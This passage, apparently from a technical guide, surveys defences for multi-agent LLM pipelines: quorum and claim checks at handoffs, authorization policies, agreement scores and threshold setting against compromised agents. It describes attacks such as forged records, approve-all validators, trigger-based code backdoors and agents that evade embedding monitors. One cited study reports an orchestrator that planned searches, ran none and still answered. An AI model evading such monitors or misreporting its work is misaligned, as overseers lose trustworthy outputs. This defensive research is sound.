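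Reading the evidence directly only works if the source is sound or the forgery leaves signs. In a test with a single forged correction notice, Opus gave the forged answer in 31 of 180 trials when the notice had the wrong date and no catalogue line. When the forger fixed both flaws, Opus gave the forged answer in 175. To catch that forgery, the designer would have needed a comparison with a separate source.

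A general warning can also help. In a smaller test with coding agents, the system without a defence gave the forged answer in 15 of 40 trials. A verifier that required a quotation from the original record reduced this to 3, and one told only that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. The difference between 3 and 1 could easily be chance. A warning takes very little effort to add, so it is worth including, although an agent that merely becomes suspicious may also reject genuine records.

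Jamshidi and colleagues' results also suggest that the three-agent chain removed more doubtful claims, while retrieved documents preserved more correct ones. A single model with retrieved documents had an accuracy of 0.798 in one table and 0.815 in another, compared with 0.769 for the chain. The single model's hallucination score was worse, at 0.333 or 0.352 compared with 0.272.

### Checking at each handoff

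Many pipelines have nothing to compare at a handoff, because the orchestrator asks one sub-agent and accepts its answer. It could instead require a quorum, a minimum number of matching results. Bappy and colleagues found 110 cases without this safeguard, in 78 of their 147 recorded runs (53.1%).

That figure is a rough guide at best. All the runs came from benchmarks with no attacker, and those on one benchmark used a single agent, so they had no sub-agents to form a quorum. In Bappy and colleagues' example, the orchestrator planned four searches, ran none, and answered from what it claimed to know of the literature. A quorum rule would not fix this unless the pipeline also checked that the searches had taken place. The study is better evidence that agents often finalize unverified answers than that they often trust one sub-agent over others.

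A quorum also requires the sub-agents to work separately. If the orchestrator shows the first result to a second sub-agent and asks whether it agrees, the second sub-agent has read that result before it gives its own answer.

A handoff check can also compare each message with what the pipeline has already established. Xie and colleagues built one that splits every message into separate claims. It passes on claims that follow from confirmed ones and returns messages with contradictory claims to the sender for rewriting. In its fastest mode, it labels the remaining claims as uncertain and lets them through. Its balanced mode looks up uncertain claims from influential agents, and its strict mode looks up all uncertain claims.

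The table gives averages over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. A safe completion is a usable final output that does not contain the attacker's claim. The costs are averages per safe completion.

| Check | Final output free of the false claim | Safe completions | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own output | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim check, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
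| Claim check, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim check, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The strict mode used almost three times as many tokens as the fastest mode for a gain of five percentage points. Most of the benefit came from blocking contradictions, which all three modes do. When Xie and colleagues kept detection but removed blocking, only 3.1% of final outputs were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence. The system therefore has to hold back a message that scores low at a handoff, because later agents will use it even if someone has logged a warning.

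Blocking too much is also a problem. Another guard in the same tests judged whole messages instead of individual claims. It kept the false claim out of 79% of final outputs, but only 11% of runs ended in a safe completion, because it interrupted so much legitimate work.

The claim check also needs good reference material. Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base for their own tests, and a pipeline without a good one would leave more claims uncertain. Worse, if the check confirms a false claim, it will block any agent that later correctly contradicts that claim.

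False alarms also add up across handoffs. If each check wrongly flags 2% of sound messages, independently of the others, then a clean run with nine handoffs has a 16.6% chance (1 − 0.98⁹) of at least one false alarm. It usually makes sense to check only the handoffs where an error would spread furthest or where the next agent is about to act.

### Before the final action

A check just before an action can instead test whether the rules permit that action. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this on a pipeline that managed a database of email records. A supervisor passed each task to a researcher, a validator and an executor in turn. The test had 36 legitimate tasks and 24 that the executor should refuse.

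In the first attack, the researchers replaced the validator with a routine that approved everything. Without further protection, the executor carried out every unsafe task. They then added an authorization step that combined a signed, single-use token tied to the task with a fixed policy listing which actions the pipeline could take on which data. Unsafe execution fell to 0%, although the validator was still compromised in every trial.

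This result came from the policy, which let no unsafe action through even without the token check. Safin and colleagues gave the attacker the secret key for signing tokens, so the attacker could forge a valid one, and the token check alone left the pipeline as vulnerable as it had been without protection. A token could still stop an attacker who lacked the key, but the experiment did not test that.

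The researchers copied the labels they used to grade the tasks into the main policy, so its perfect score shows only that the executor enforced it. A second policy, written without the labels, also allowed no unsafe actions. But the same team wrote both policies and the tasks, so the second result is weaker evidence that a real organization could write an equally accurate policy.

In the second attack, the researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval, and the validator, now working normally, judged the task. The forgery made the validator too strict. It approved no unsafe tasks, but the pipeline blocked 49.1% of the legitimate ones. The authorization step did not cause these false alarms, since the rate was 59.3% without it and the difference was within the range of chance. Under the first attack, where the validator approved everything, the authorization step blocked no legitimate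 tasks.

Safin and colleagues cut the false-alarm rate to 7.4% by adding an observer, an agent that removed forged approvals before the validator saw them. The validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy blocked all of them, so the designers could make the validator less strict without letting unsafe actions through. The forged approvals were easy to recognize and all the agents used the same model, so subtler forgeries could produce worse results.

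Such a policy is a useful last check because the agents cannot override it, even by unanimous approval. But it checks only the type of action and the data involved. If the rules allow the pipeline to email a customer, the policy will not block an email that gives the wrong temperature for a part. The pipeline has to compare that figure with the data sheet, or with another agent's independent answer, before it sends the email.

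## Computing the score

Suppose five agents each look up the highest temperature a part can withstand. Four report 120°C (answer A) and one reports 210°C (answer B). The table shows several ways to turn these answers into a score, where n is the number of agents and p is the share of answers in one group.

| Score | Formula | Inputs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | agents giving the answer / n | Short answers in a fixed format | Counts paraphrases as different answers |
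| Leave-one-out agreement | other agents giving the same answer / (n − 1) | Short answers in a fixed format | Gives 0 to an agent that alone is right |
| Entropy over groups of answers | −Σ p ln p | Answers grouped by meaning | Gives 0 when every agent makes the same mistake |
| Mean pairwise similarity | average similarity over all pairs of outputs | A similarity measure, often based on embeddings | Rates two texts as alike when they differ in one crucial fact |
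| Two-way entailment | 1 if each text implies the other, otherwise 0 | An entailment model or a language model | Treats an extra detail as a disagreement |
| Likelihood under another model | average log probability per token | Token probabilities from the other model | Penalizes unusual wording |

### Four answers against one

If four of five agents answer A and one answers B, the vote share of A is 4/5 = 0.8 and that of B is 0.2. Leave-one-out agreement is the fraction of the other agents that gave the same answer. Each agent that answered A matches three of the other four, so it scores 0.75, while the agent that answered B matches none and scores 0. For an answer with vote share v in a group of n agents, the leave-one-out score is (nv − 1)/(n − 1), so the two measures rank answers identically when n is fixed. Their rankings can differ across groups of different sizes. An agent that nobody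 agrees with has a vote share of 0.5 in a group of two and 0.1 in a group of ten, but its leave-one-out score is 0 in both.

If four of five agents give the same answer, the entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50 nats, the unit for entropy with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all five agreed and ln 5 = 1.61 if they gave five different answers. Dividing 0.50 by ln 5 gives 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) uses this scaling to compare runs with different numbers of samples.

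Six of the ten pairs of agents match, so the mean pairwise similarity is 0.6. The five leave-one-out scores have the same average.

Entropy and mean pairwise similarity measure how much the agents disagree on a question, but they don't identify which agent to doubt. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) notes the same limit in two other scores, one that counts the distinct meanings in a set of answers and one based on the eigenvalues of a similarity graph. Leave-one-out agreement measures how well one agent's answer matches the others, so it is the score to use when deciding whether to pass that agent's output on. The vote share of the most common answer measures overall agreement on the question, while the vote share of a particular agent's answer measures support for that answer.

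None of these numbers shows that A is right, since the four agents that gave it may all have read the same outdated page.

Entropy also depends on how the minority splits. A 3–2 split has an entropy of 0.67 and a 3–1–1 split has 0.95, although the leading answer has 60% of the votes in both. An entropy alarm is therefore more sensitive to two agents making unrelated mistakes than to two agents repeating the same false answer, as they would if an attacker controlled both.

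### Grouping answers by meaning

An exact comparison of free-text answers treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own entropy score, which compares normalized strings and so can overstate how much a wordy model's answers vary.

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before calculating the entropy. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers from one model to the same question. They put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. Their main version uses the model's probabilities for its answers. A simpler version uses just the number of answers in each group and performed about as well, so the method also works with agents that return only text.

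Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

Two-way entailment can separate answers that differ only in an unimportant detail. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB launched its digital service, and some samples gave "1 October 1998" while others gave "1998". The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

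Pishehvar and colleagues had a similar problem with a question about the capital of Australia. Several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented details about its region or history. The shorter answers did not imply those details, so the normalized entropy rose to its maximum of 1.0 even though almost all the samples agreed on the capital. They fixed this by extracting a short final answer from each sample before comparing them. Extraction also removes the invented details from the comparison, so a pipeline that passes on the full text needs a separate check for them.

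Including the question with each answer can also affect the comparison. When Pishehvar and colleagues did this, their entailment model failed to match answers that were almost identical, probably because it had not been trained on text in that format. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), which groups answers by their embeddings instead of by entailment, adds the question to give short answers some context. A designer should try the comparison with and without the question on a few pairs of answers that clearly do or do not match.

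A general-purpose language model can do the grouping instead. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which this approach was about 94% accurate on short factual questions. The most common error was placing long-winded refusals that meant the same thing in separate groups.

Grouping can also merge answers that do not match. The method in *HEDGE* (2025) puts three answers in one group if the first matches the second and the second matches the third, even if the first and third do not match. It includes a contradiction filter to keep opposite answers apart.

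Two long texts may agree on only some of their claims. *SeSE* (2025) reports that DeBERTa, a widely used entailment model, performed poorly at judging whether long responses supported short claims. Farquhar and colleagues instead split biographies written by GPT-4 into individual claims. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer, asked GPT-4 each question three times, and calculated the entropy of the new answers together with the original claim. In a multi-agent pipeline, other agents could answer these questions without seeing the original text.

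Semantic entropy detects answers that vary, so it misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and found an AUROC of only 0.58.

A high AUROC can also be misleading. On synthetic arithmetic problems, Pishehvar and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 for semantic entropy in two runs. A simple difficulty rule, based on the number of digits and operations in the question, scored 0.839 and 0.830 without calling a model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, entropy scored 0.871 and difficulty only 0.649, so there the extra samples did provide information beyond difficulty. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, five samples were enough, with an AUROC of 0.865 compared with 0.791 for three samples and 0.862 for ten. All the GSM8K results come from one small model, Gemma-3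 1B.

### Similarity within and between models

A designer can score how similar each pair of answers is instead of sorting the answers into groups. The usual method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate two averages for each model. Call the average similarity among the model's own answers W, and the average similarity between its answers and those of other models C. Then:

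- 1 − W is the model's inconsistency with itself
- 1 − C is its total uncertainty
- W − C is the disagreement with other models that its own inconsistency does not explain

Suppose the five agents in the temperature example run on five different models, and each gives the same answer every time. With exact matching as the similarity measure, the model that answers 210°C has W = 1 and C = 0, so W − C is 1. Resampling that model alone would not reveal a problem. Each of the other models has W = 1 and C = 0.75, so W − C is 0.25. Here C is the leave-one-out score.

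Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They compared using two answers from each of the five models with using ten answers from one model, so that both methods used the same number of samples. Even among the 5% of answers where a model was most consistent with itself, wrong answers had significantly higher values of W − C than right ones. The measure was most informative on translation and on tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions.

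The formula for W includes each answer's similarity to itself, which is always 1. With only two answers, W therefore cannot fall below 0.5 under exact matching, even if the answers differ. A designer with few samples should leave out these self-comparisons.

Entropy can be divided in a similar way. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) pools programs from several models, groups them by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the pool. The pool's entropy equals the average entropy within each model plus a term for disagreement between models. If two models each repeat a single wrong program, and the two programs differ, the entropy within each model is 0 but the entropy of the pool is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

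### How HUMBR selects an output

HUMBR, short for Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk, selects the output that is most similar to the others. Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026) developed it at Meta and describe it in *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*. It returns one of the existing outputs, because asking a model to summarize them all could introduce new errors. The method has five steps:

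1. Several models answer the same prompt at different temperatures, a setting that controls how much their outputs vary. Meta's production system uses four models at four temperatures, for 16 outputs.
2. For each pair of outputs, the system calculates the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It also calculates ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between.
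3. It combines the two as U = α × cosine + (1 − α) × ROUGE-L. Fang and colleagues set α to 0.65 in production and 0.6 in their benchmark tests.
4. It gives each output a score equal to its average U with the other N − 1 outputs.
5. It selects the output with the highest score, or abstains if that score is below a threshold, which is 0.8 in production.

If U were 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the score in step 4 would be the leave-one-out score. HUMBR extends the same idea to text that rarely matches word for word.

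This example uses α = 0.6. The ROUGE-L values are calculated from the sentences, with "120°C" treated as one word. The cosines are assumed to be 0.95 for the first and second outputs, 0.85 for the first and third, and 0.82 for the second and third.

| Output | Score |
|---|---|
| The part can withstand 120°C | 0.74 |
| The part can withstand 210°C | 0.69 |
| It tolerates temperatures up to 120°C | 0.54 |

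HUMBR ranks the first output highest, but it ranks the output with the wrong temperature above a correct paraphrase because it shares four of its five words with the first output. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would abstain. But if the first two outputs were the only ones, both would score 0.89 and the system would return one of them, even though they contradict each other.

The method assumes that correct answers cluster together while errors scatter. Fang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability that wrong outputs form the cluster. Their calculation allows for correlated errors among samples from one model but treats errors from different models as independent. Since different models often make the same mistakes, the true probability could exceed this bound.

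Fang and colleagues used HUMBR to choose among eight outputs from two models on TruthfulQA. Its choice was both true and informative 80.3% of the time, compared with 76.5% when a language model chose the most consistent output and 69.5% for a single output. A selector with access to the reference answers reached only 81.5%. These results show that the most central output is often a good choice. Fang and colleagues switched off the threshold for this test, so it did not measure whether a low score reliably identifies a bad output.

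In a blind test on legal texts, Meta's experts preferred HUMBR's drafts to human drafts in 30 of 37 comparisons. The sample included only cases where both experts agreed. The experts also saw passages in isolation, which counted against human drafters who had defined their terms elsewhere in the document.

HUMBR's scores can also help monitor agents over time. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking how far each model's outputs tend to be from the selected output, and reducing the weight of a model that often differs. A model that is more accurate than the rest would also differ often, so someone should check a few of its answers before doing so.

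### What embedding similarity misses

Embeddings are good at detecting a change of topic but can miss a false statement in fluent, on-topic text. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested a detector that used embeddings, entailment and word-level similarity to compare answers with their source documents. Sinha set the threshold to catch about 95% of the answers that were unfaithful to their source.

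| Test set | Unfaithful answers caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio, written by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth, written by six models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval, written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

On HaluEval, this detector was no better than chance, because flagging 95% of answers at random would give a false alarm rate of 95%. Embeddings alone, entailment alone and a larger embedding model from OpenAI also had false alarm rates of 100% there.

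The detector did well on Natural Questions because a swapped answer usually has little to do with the document. ChatGPT's errors were harder to detect. Sinha examined 30 of them and classified 87% as subtle rewordings or plausible inferences that introduced a factual error.

When asked directly whether each HaluEval answer was faithful to its source, GPT-4o-mini had a false alarm rate of 7%. It caught only 67% of the unfaithful answers, but Sinha estimates that embeddings would have had a false alarm rate of about 78% at that detection rate. A combination of two entailment models did better than embeddings but still had a false alarm rate of 57%.

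The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because the models that wrote the answers are old and some samples were small (RAGTruth's test set had only 65 faithful answers). Sinha compared answers with documents rather than with other agents' answers, but the same weakness affects comparisons between agents, since "120°C" and "210°C" can appear in otherwise identical sentences. A designer should extract the numbers, names and dates and compare them exactly, or ask a capable language model whether the two texts make the same claims. Relying on embeddings would also help attackers who write messages that resemble honest ones.

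### Likelihood under another model

A second model can evaluate an answer without writing its own. It reads the question and the answer and calculates how likely it would have been to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, turn these probabilities into a score called cross-model perplexity:

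exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the second model's probability for token t, given the question and the earlier tokens. A high score means disagreement. If the second model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the score is 2, and if it gives every token 0.1, the score is 10. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and a Qwen model gave "1942" a low probability.

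Gorbett and Jana compared this score with two methods that require a model to generate new answers. One checks whether the second model's answer matches the first model's, and the other computes semantic entropy over ten answers sampled from the first model. The table gives average AUROCs for pairs in which the second model was more accurate than the first by over five percentage points.

| Task | Cross-model perplexity | Matching answers | Semantic entropy |
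|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 0.749 | 0.756 | 0.611 |
| TriviaQA with documents | 0.679 | 0.782 | 0.747 |
| TriviaQA without documents | 0.761 | 0.789 | 0.804 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.623 | 0.898 | 0.728 |

Checking whether the answers match worked better than perplexity on all four tasks, especially in mathematics. Perplexity takes less compute because the second model only has to process the answer, but it requires token probabilities, which some model providers do not offer.

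The score fails when both models lack the same knowledge. For one pair with similar accuracy on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance. The score can also penalize a correct answer for its wording. Gorbett and Jana did not test it on generated code or tampered outputs.

Models also divide text into tokens differently, which complicates methods that compare their probabilities token by token. In *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025) give less weight to tokens on which a model differs sharply from the group average, because mismatched vocabularies often cause these differences. Their method is for combining models as they generate text, not for flagging finished outputs.

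### Cross-model validation of code

McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, proposes a likelihood score to detect code from a tampered model. An attacker could, for example, release a model that inserts a vulnerability only when it sees a particular copyright notice. Under the proposal, several independently trained models write a program for the same task. Each model then calculates the average log probability per token, L, of the programs that the others wrote. The score of program cᵢ is:

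score(cᵢ) = −(1/(n − 1)) Σ L(cᵢ, Mⱼ)

where the sum runs over every model Mⱼ except the one that wrote cᵢ. Log probabilities are never positive, so the minus sign makes the score zero or more. A lower score is better, and the system selects the program with the lowest. One sentence in the paper gets this backwards, stating that a low likelihood would reduce a malicious program's score. Under the formula, it would raise it.

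The proposal assumes that the models' origins differ enough that they don't share a hidden vulnerability. It also assumes that the malicious change is large relative to the program, because the score averages over every token. Suppose a program has 200 tokens, and the honest models give ordinary tokens an average log probability of −0.5 and malicious ones −6. A clean program scores 0.50. One with 50 malicious tokens scores 1.88, which is easy to notice, but one with five scores only 0.64. An honest program in an unusual style could score higher, and a real vulnerability may need only one changed condition.

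As written, the formula also omits the task, because each token's probability depends only on the earlier code. A natural-looking program that solves the wrong problem could therefore score well. Including the task in the other models' input, as Gorbett and Jana do with the question, would address this.

McDanel reports no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that the method catches malicious code. An alternative is to run all the programs on the same inputs and compare their results, as in N-version programming. This doesn't penalize differences in style, but it will miss a vulnerability that none of the inputs triggers.

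### Missing and malformed outputs

Suppose three of five agents answer A, one answers B and one times out. The leave-one-out score for each A is 2/3 = 0.67 if the calculation ignores the missing answer, and 2/4 = 0.50 if it counts the missing answer as a disagreement. Counting it as half a match gives 2.5/4 = 0.63. With a threshold of 0.6, the system flags A only if the missing answer counts as a disagreement.

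*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* records one agent's rating of another as 0.5, the halfway value, when the rating can't be read. That keeps the system running, but it makes a technical failure look like a moderate opinion. It is usually better to retry once, leave the agent out if it fails again, and record how many valid answers the score is based on. If too few remain, the system should abstain. Two blank outputs should never count as a match, even though their text is identical.

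Truncated answers are harder to notice. If a model reaches its token limit partway through a calculation, a program that reads the last number may record an intermediate result as the answer. Pishehvar and colleagues raised their limit from 128 to 256 tokens to leave room for reasoning. The program should also check that the model finished its answer.

Refusals need a category of their own. Otherwise, two agents that decline to answer in different words will appear to disagree.

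### Paraphrases and tasks with several correct answers

The simplest way to handle paraphrases is to prevent them by having each agent explain itself in free text but put its answer in a separate field with a fixed format and unit. A program can then convert "120 degrees Celsius" and "120°C" to the same value, and an entailment model or language model can compare the remaining text. The designer should also decide how precise an answer has to be, so that a year and a full date match when only the year matters.

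Tasks with several correct answers are harder to score. If two agents are asked to name a metal that withstands 120°C, one may say aluminium and the other steel. Both are right, but each has a leave-one-out score of 0.

*Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) applies agreement scores to translation and summarization, where many outputs can be good. The method compares the meanings of several models' outputs, returns the highest-scoring one if agreement is high, and otherwise passes the task to a larger model. This suits tasks where good outputs have similar meanings, but it would not help where they differ in meaning, as "aluminium" and "steel" do.

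When a question asks for a suitable metal and several would qualify, the designer can instead ask each agent to list every suitable metal in a catalogue, then compare the lists item by item. Alternatively, each agent can answer separately and then judge whether the other answers meet the requirement, but this requires agents capable of judging correctly. When Gorbett and Jana asked models with at most 8 billion parameters whether an answer was correct, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.53 on three of the four tasks, where 0.5 is chance level.

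Two sound plans may take different steps, such as opening the same files in a different order. For actions, it therefore makes more sense to compare the details that determine the result, such as the recipient and amount of a payment.

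## Setting the threshold and measuring its cost in utility

In the yes/no example from the start, false alarms rise quickly as the threshold gets stricter. An attacker controls one of the five agents, and each honest agent is right 80% of the time. The check flags any answer shared by too few of the other four agents.

| Other agents that must give the same answer | Attacker's answers flagged | False alarms during the attack | False alarms with no attacker |
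|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 41.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| At least 2 | 81.9% | 10.4% | 2.7% |
| At least 3 | 97.3% | 48.8% | 18.1% |
| All 4 | 99.8% | 100% | 59.0% |

Requiring three matches instead of two catches 15 more of every 100 attacks, but it raises the false alarm rate from 2.7% to 18.1% when nobody is attacking. Requiring all four to match lets a single compromised agent block every right answer.

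With five agents, the leave-one-out score can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so no threshold gives a result between these rows. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.45, for example, flag the same answers. Finer control requires more agents or a graded score, such as text similarity.

### How many flags are right

Sound outputs usually far outnumber compromised ones, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are compromised, and the check catches 85% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags 17 compromised outputs and 49 sound ones.

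| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The check flags 66 outputs, of which 17 (26%) are compromised. It is still useful, because only 0.3% of the outputs it passes are compromised, compared with 2% of all outputs. But the 49 false alarms matter if each one stops a job or takes up someone's time.

If π is the share of outputs that are compromised, d the share of those that the check catches, and f the false alarm rate, then the share of flags that are right is

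πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If one output in 1,000 were compromised, only 1.7% of the same check's flags would be correct, compared with 94% on a test set in which half the outputs are attacks. A designer who estimates this share from a balanced test set will therefore badly overestimate it for live use.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a stricter threshold would catch 95% of attacks and wrongly flag 15% of sound outputs. Per 1,000 outputs, it would catch two more attacks and raise 98 more false alarms, so it is worth using only if a missed attack does at least 49 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true for payments but probably not for draft summaries.

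### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

To set a threshold, the designer needs outputs known to be sound and outputs known to be compromised, from tasks like the pipeline's own. The designer scores one part of this set, decides on the highest acceptable false alarm rate, say 5%, and sets the threshold at the score that 5% of the sound outputs fall below. The designer then tests the threshold on the rest of the set to measure how many attacks it catches and how many false alarms it raises.

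Small sets give rough estimates. If the set contains 20 attacks and the check catches 17, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 64% to 95%. *Learning What to Skip* (2026), which sets thresholds for saving steps in multi-agent workflows, accounts for this uncertainty by requiring an upper confidence bound on the rate of harm to stay below a limit. Even with no harm in 50 cases, this bound is about 5% at 95% confidence. The method also tests each data source separately, because a threshold that works on average can fail on one kind of task.

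Thresholds from other studies may not suit a new system. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a language model scored whether messages disclosed private information. The study tested every threshold from 0.35 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 and, among those with a false alarm rate below 5%, chose the one with the highest F1, a measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of disclosures caught. The chosen threshold, 0.50, had an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for an earlier study's threshold of 0.72. This comparison favours 0.50 because the study chose that threshold using the same sample.

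*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tested how well a threshold carries over to new data. It used one half of a test set to choose thresholds for abandoning an answer partway through. In the other half, the share of answers abandoned was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. This is a best case, because random halves of one test set are about as alike as two samples can be. The result also concerns how often the system abstains, which is easier to control than how often it is wrong.

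*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aims to limit the error rate among the answers a system accepts. The method assumes that the held-out data and future data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. A model update or a new kind of task can break this assumption, and an attacker who changes tactics breaks it deliberately. The designer should repeat the calibration after every change to the models or prompts, and include attacks designed to get past the check.

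### When honest answers vary as much as attacks

For some scores, no threshold works well. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) found this in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, using a protocol in which ten agents, up to two of them malicious, judge climate claims. Each agent gives a verdict, a written rationale and its evidence. If at least five agents share a verdict and their texts are similar enough, the protocol produces a signed record of the verdict and its meaning. If the texts differ too much, it can still certify the verdict alone.

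"Similar enough" means the embeddings lie within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of a central one, a cosine similarity of at least 0.80. Xu and colleagues chose this admissibility radius using 20 separate tasks.

They then tested attackers that gave the same verdict as the honest agents and cited real evidence but corrupted the reasoning. Some attacks quietly widened or narrowed the scope of the conclusion, and others substituted an argument the evidence did not support. Half the honest outputs were more than 0.53 radians from the honest centre, and a tenth were more than 0.99 radians away. The radius of 0.65 therefore already excluded over a tenth of honest outputs.

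Keeping 90% of them would require a radius of 0.99, or 0.94 on a larger sample. The median distances for the four groups of attacks ranged from 0.58 to 0.85, so either radius would admit at least half of the attacks in each group. Xu and colleagues describe this as admitting every group, but individual attacks could still fall outside the radius.

The next table shows how many attacks each method caught when its threshold was set to flag 5% of honest outputs. The ranges cover attackers with and without an instruction to imitate the honest agents' style.

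| Method | Changed scope | Substituted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between embeddings | 0–2% | 6–8% |
| Word overlap with the other agents | 38–40% | 68–80% |
| Overlap in cited evidence | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o judging support for each claim | 10–30% | 40–50% |

Word overlap here compares an output with the words that appear in more than half of the other agents' outputs. It did best because the attacks changed particular words while keeping the topic and verdict, and such changes tend to have little effect on embeddings. But an attacker could reuse the honest agents' words to say something different, which Xu and colleagues did not test. The figures for GPT-4o come from only ten attacks per group.

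The same embedding model had achieved a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.99 on attacks that changed the verdict, but only 0.62 to 0.74 on attacks that kept it. A threshold that works against one kind of attack may therefore be nearly useless against another.

Changing the output format helped more than changing the radius. In a smaller test with eight tasks, Xu and colleagues compared free-text rationales with answers of at most six words. The radius needed to keep 90% of honest outputs fell from 0.68 to 0.44, while the median attack stayed at a distance of 0.67 to 0.69. The typical attack was just inside the radius with free text and well outside it with short answers. However, the attacks were cruder in this test, and answers this short leave no reasoning to check. Comparing such short answers as plain text also works about as well as comparing their embeddings.

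The protocol also needed a threshold on the vote. In one round, the honest agents split five to three for "insufficient evidence". Two malicious agents voted "support", which tied the vote, and the verdict became "support" under the tie-break rule. Requiring a lead of at least one vote prevented this and reduced the share of rounds that reached a decision by at most two percentage points. To guarantee that malicious votes have not changed which verdict leads, the lead must exceed the number of malicious agents, so it would have to be at least three votes here.

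### What to do with a flagged output

| Response to a low score | When it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the output and use the other agents' | The other agents are independent and mostly sound | The dropped output was the only right one |
| Regenerate the output | The error was a chance slip | The same poisoned source produces the same error |
| Add more agents | The first few agents were split | The new agents share the error |
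| Ask a person | The person can check the evidence | Many false alarms lead the person to approve outputs without reading them |
| Withhold the answer | A missing answer does little harm | Users lose sound answers |

Dropping an output takes little effort, but it relies on the majority being right. Asking a person or withholding the answer is safer when an action can't be undone.

Regenerating can help an attacker if the pipeline keeps trying until an output passes. Suppose a poisoned page compromises every attempt, and each compromised output has a 15% chance of passing the check. With two retries, the chance that one gets through rises to 1 − 0.85³ = 38.6%. Designers should therefore limit retries and use a different source or model for each.

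Whether replacing flagged outputs improves the results depends on more than how well the score finds errors. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, calculates the gain as the number of wrong answers that the replacement fixes minus the number of right answers that it spoils. Let e be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, r the chance that a replacement fixes a wrong answer, and h the chance that it spoils a right one. The average gain per flag is

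er − (1 − e)h

Replacement is worthwhile only if this exceeds its cost, measured in the same units.

In the base-rate example, 17 of the 66 flagged outputs are compromised. If regenerating fixes 60% of those and spoils 10% of the 49 sound ones, it fixes about ten outputs and spoils about five. If it fixes only 20%, it fixes about three and still spoils about five, so leaving the flagged outputs alone would be better.

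Individual agents can also abstain from a vote when they are unsure. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) derives a bound on the probability that a group of such agents hallucinates. But a compromised agent can always vote, and each time an honest agent abstains, the compromised agent's share of the votes increases.

### Confidence, abstention and recovery

Agreement can help estimate confidence in an answer, decide whether to withhold it, or recover the right one. Sethi tested these uses separately, mostly by comparing repeated outputs of a single model. In the main method, the model answered a question and then answered three rewordings of it. If fewer than half of those three answers matched the first, a new sample replaced the first answer.

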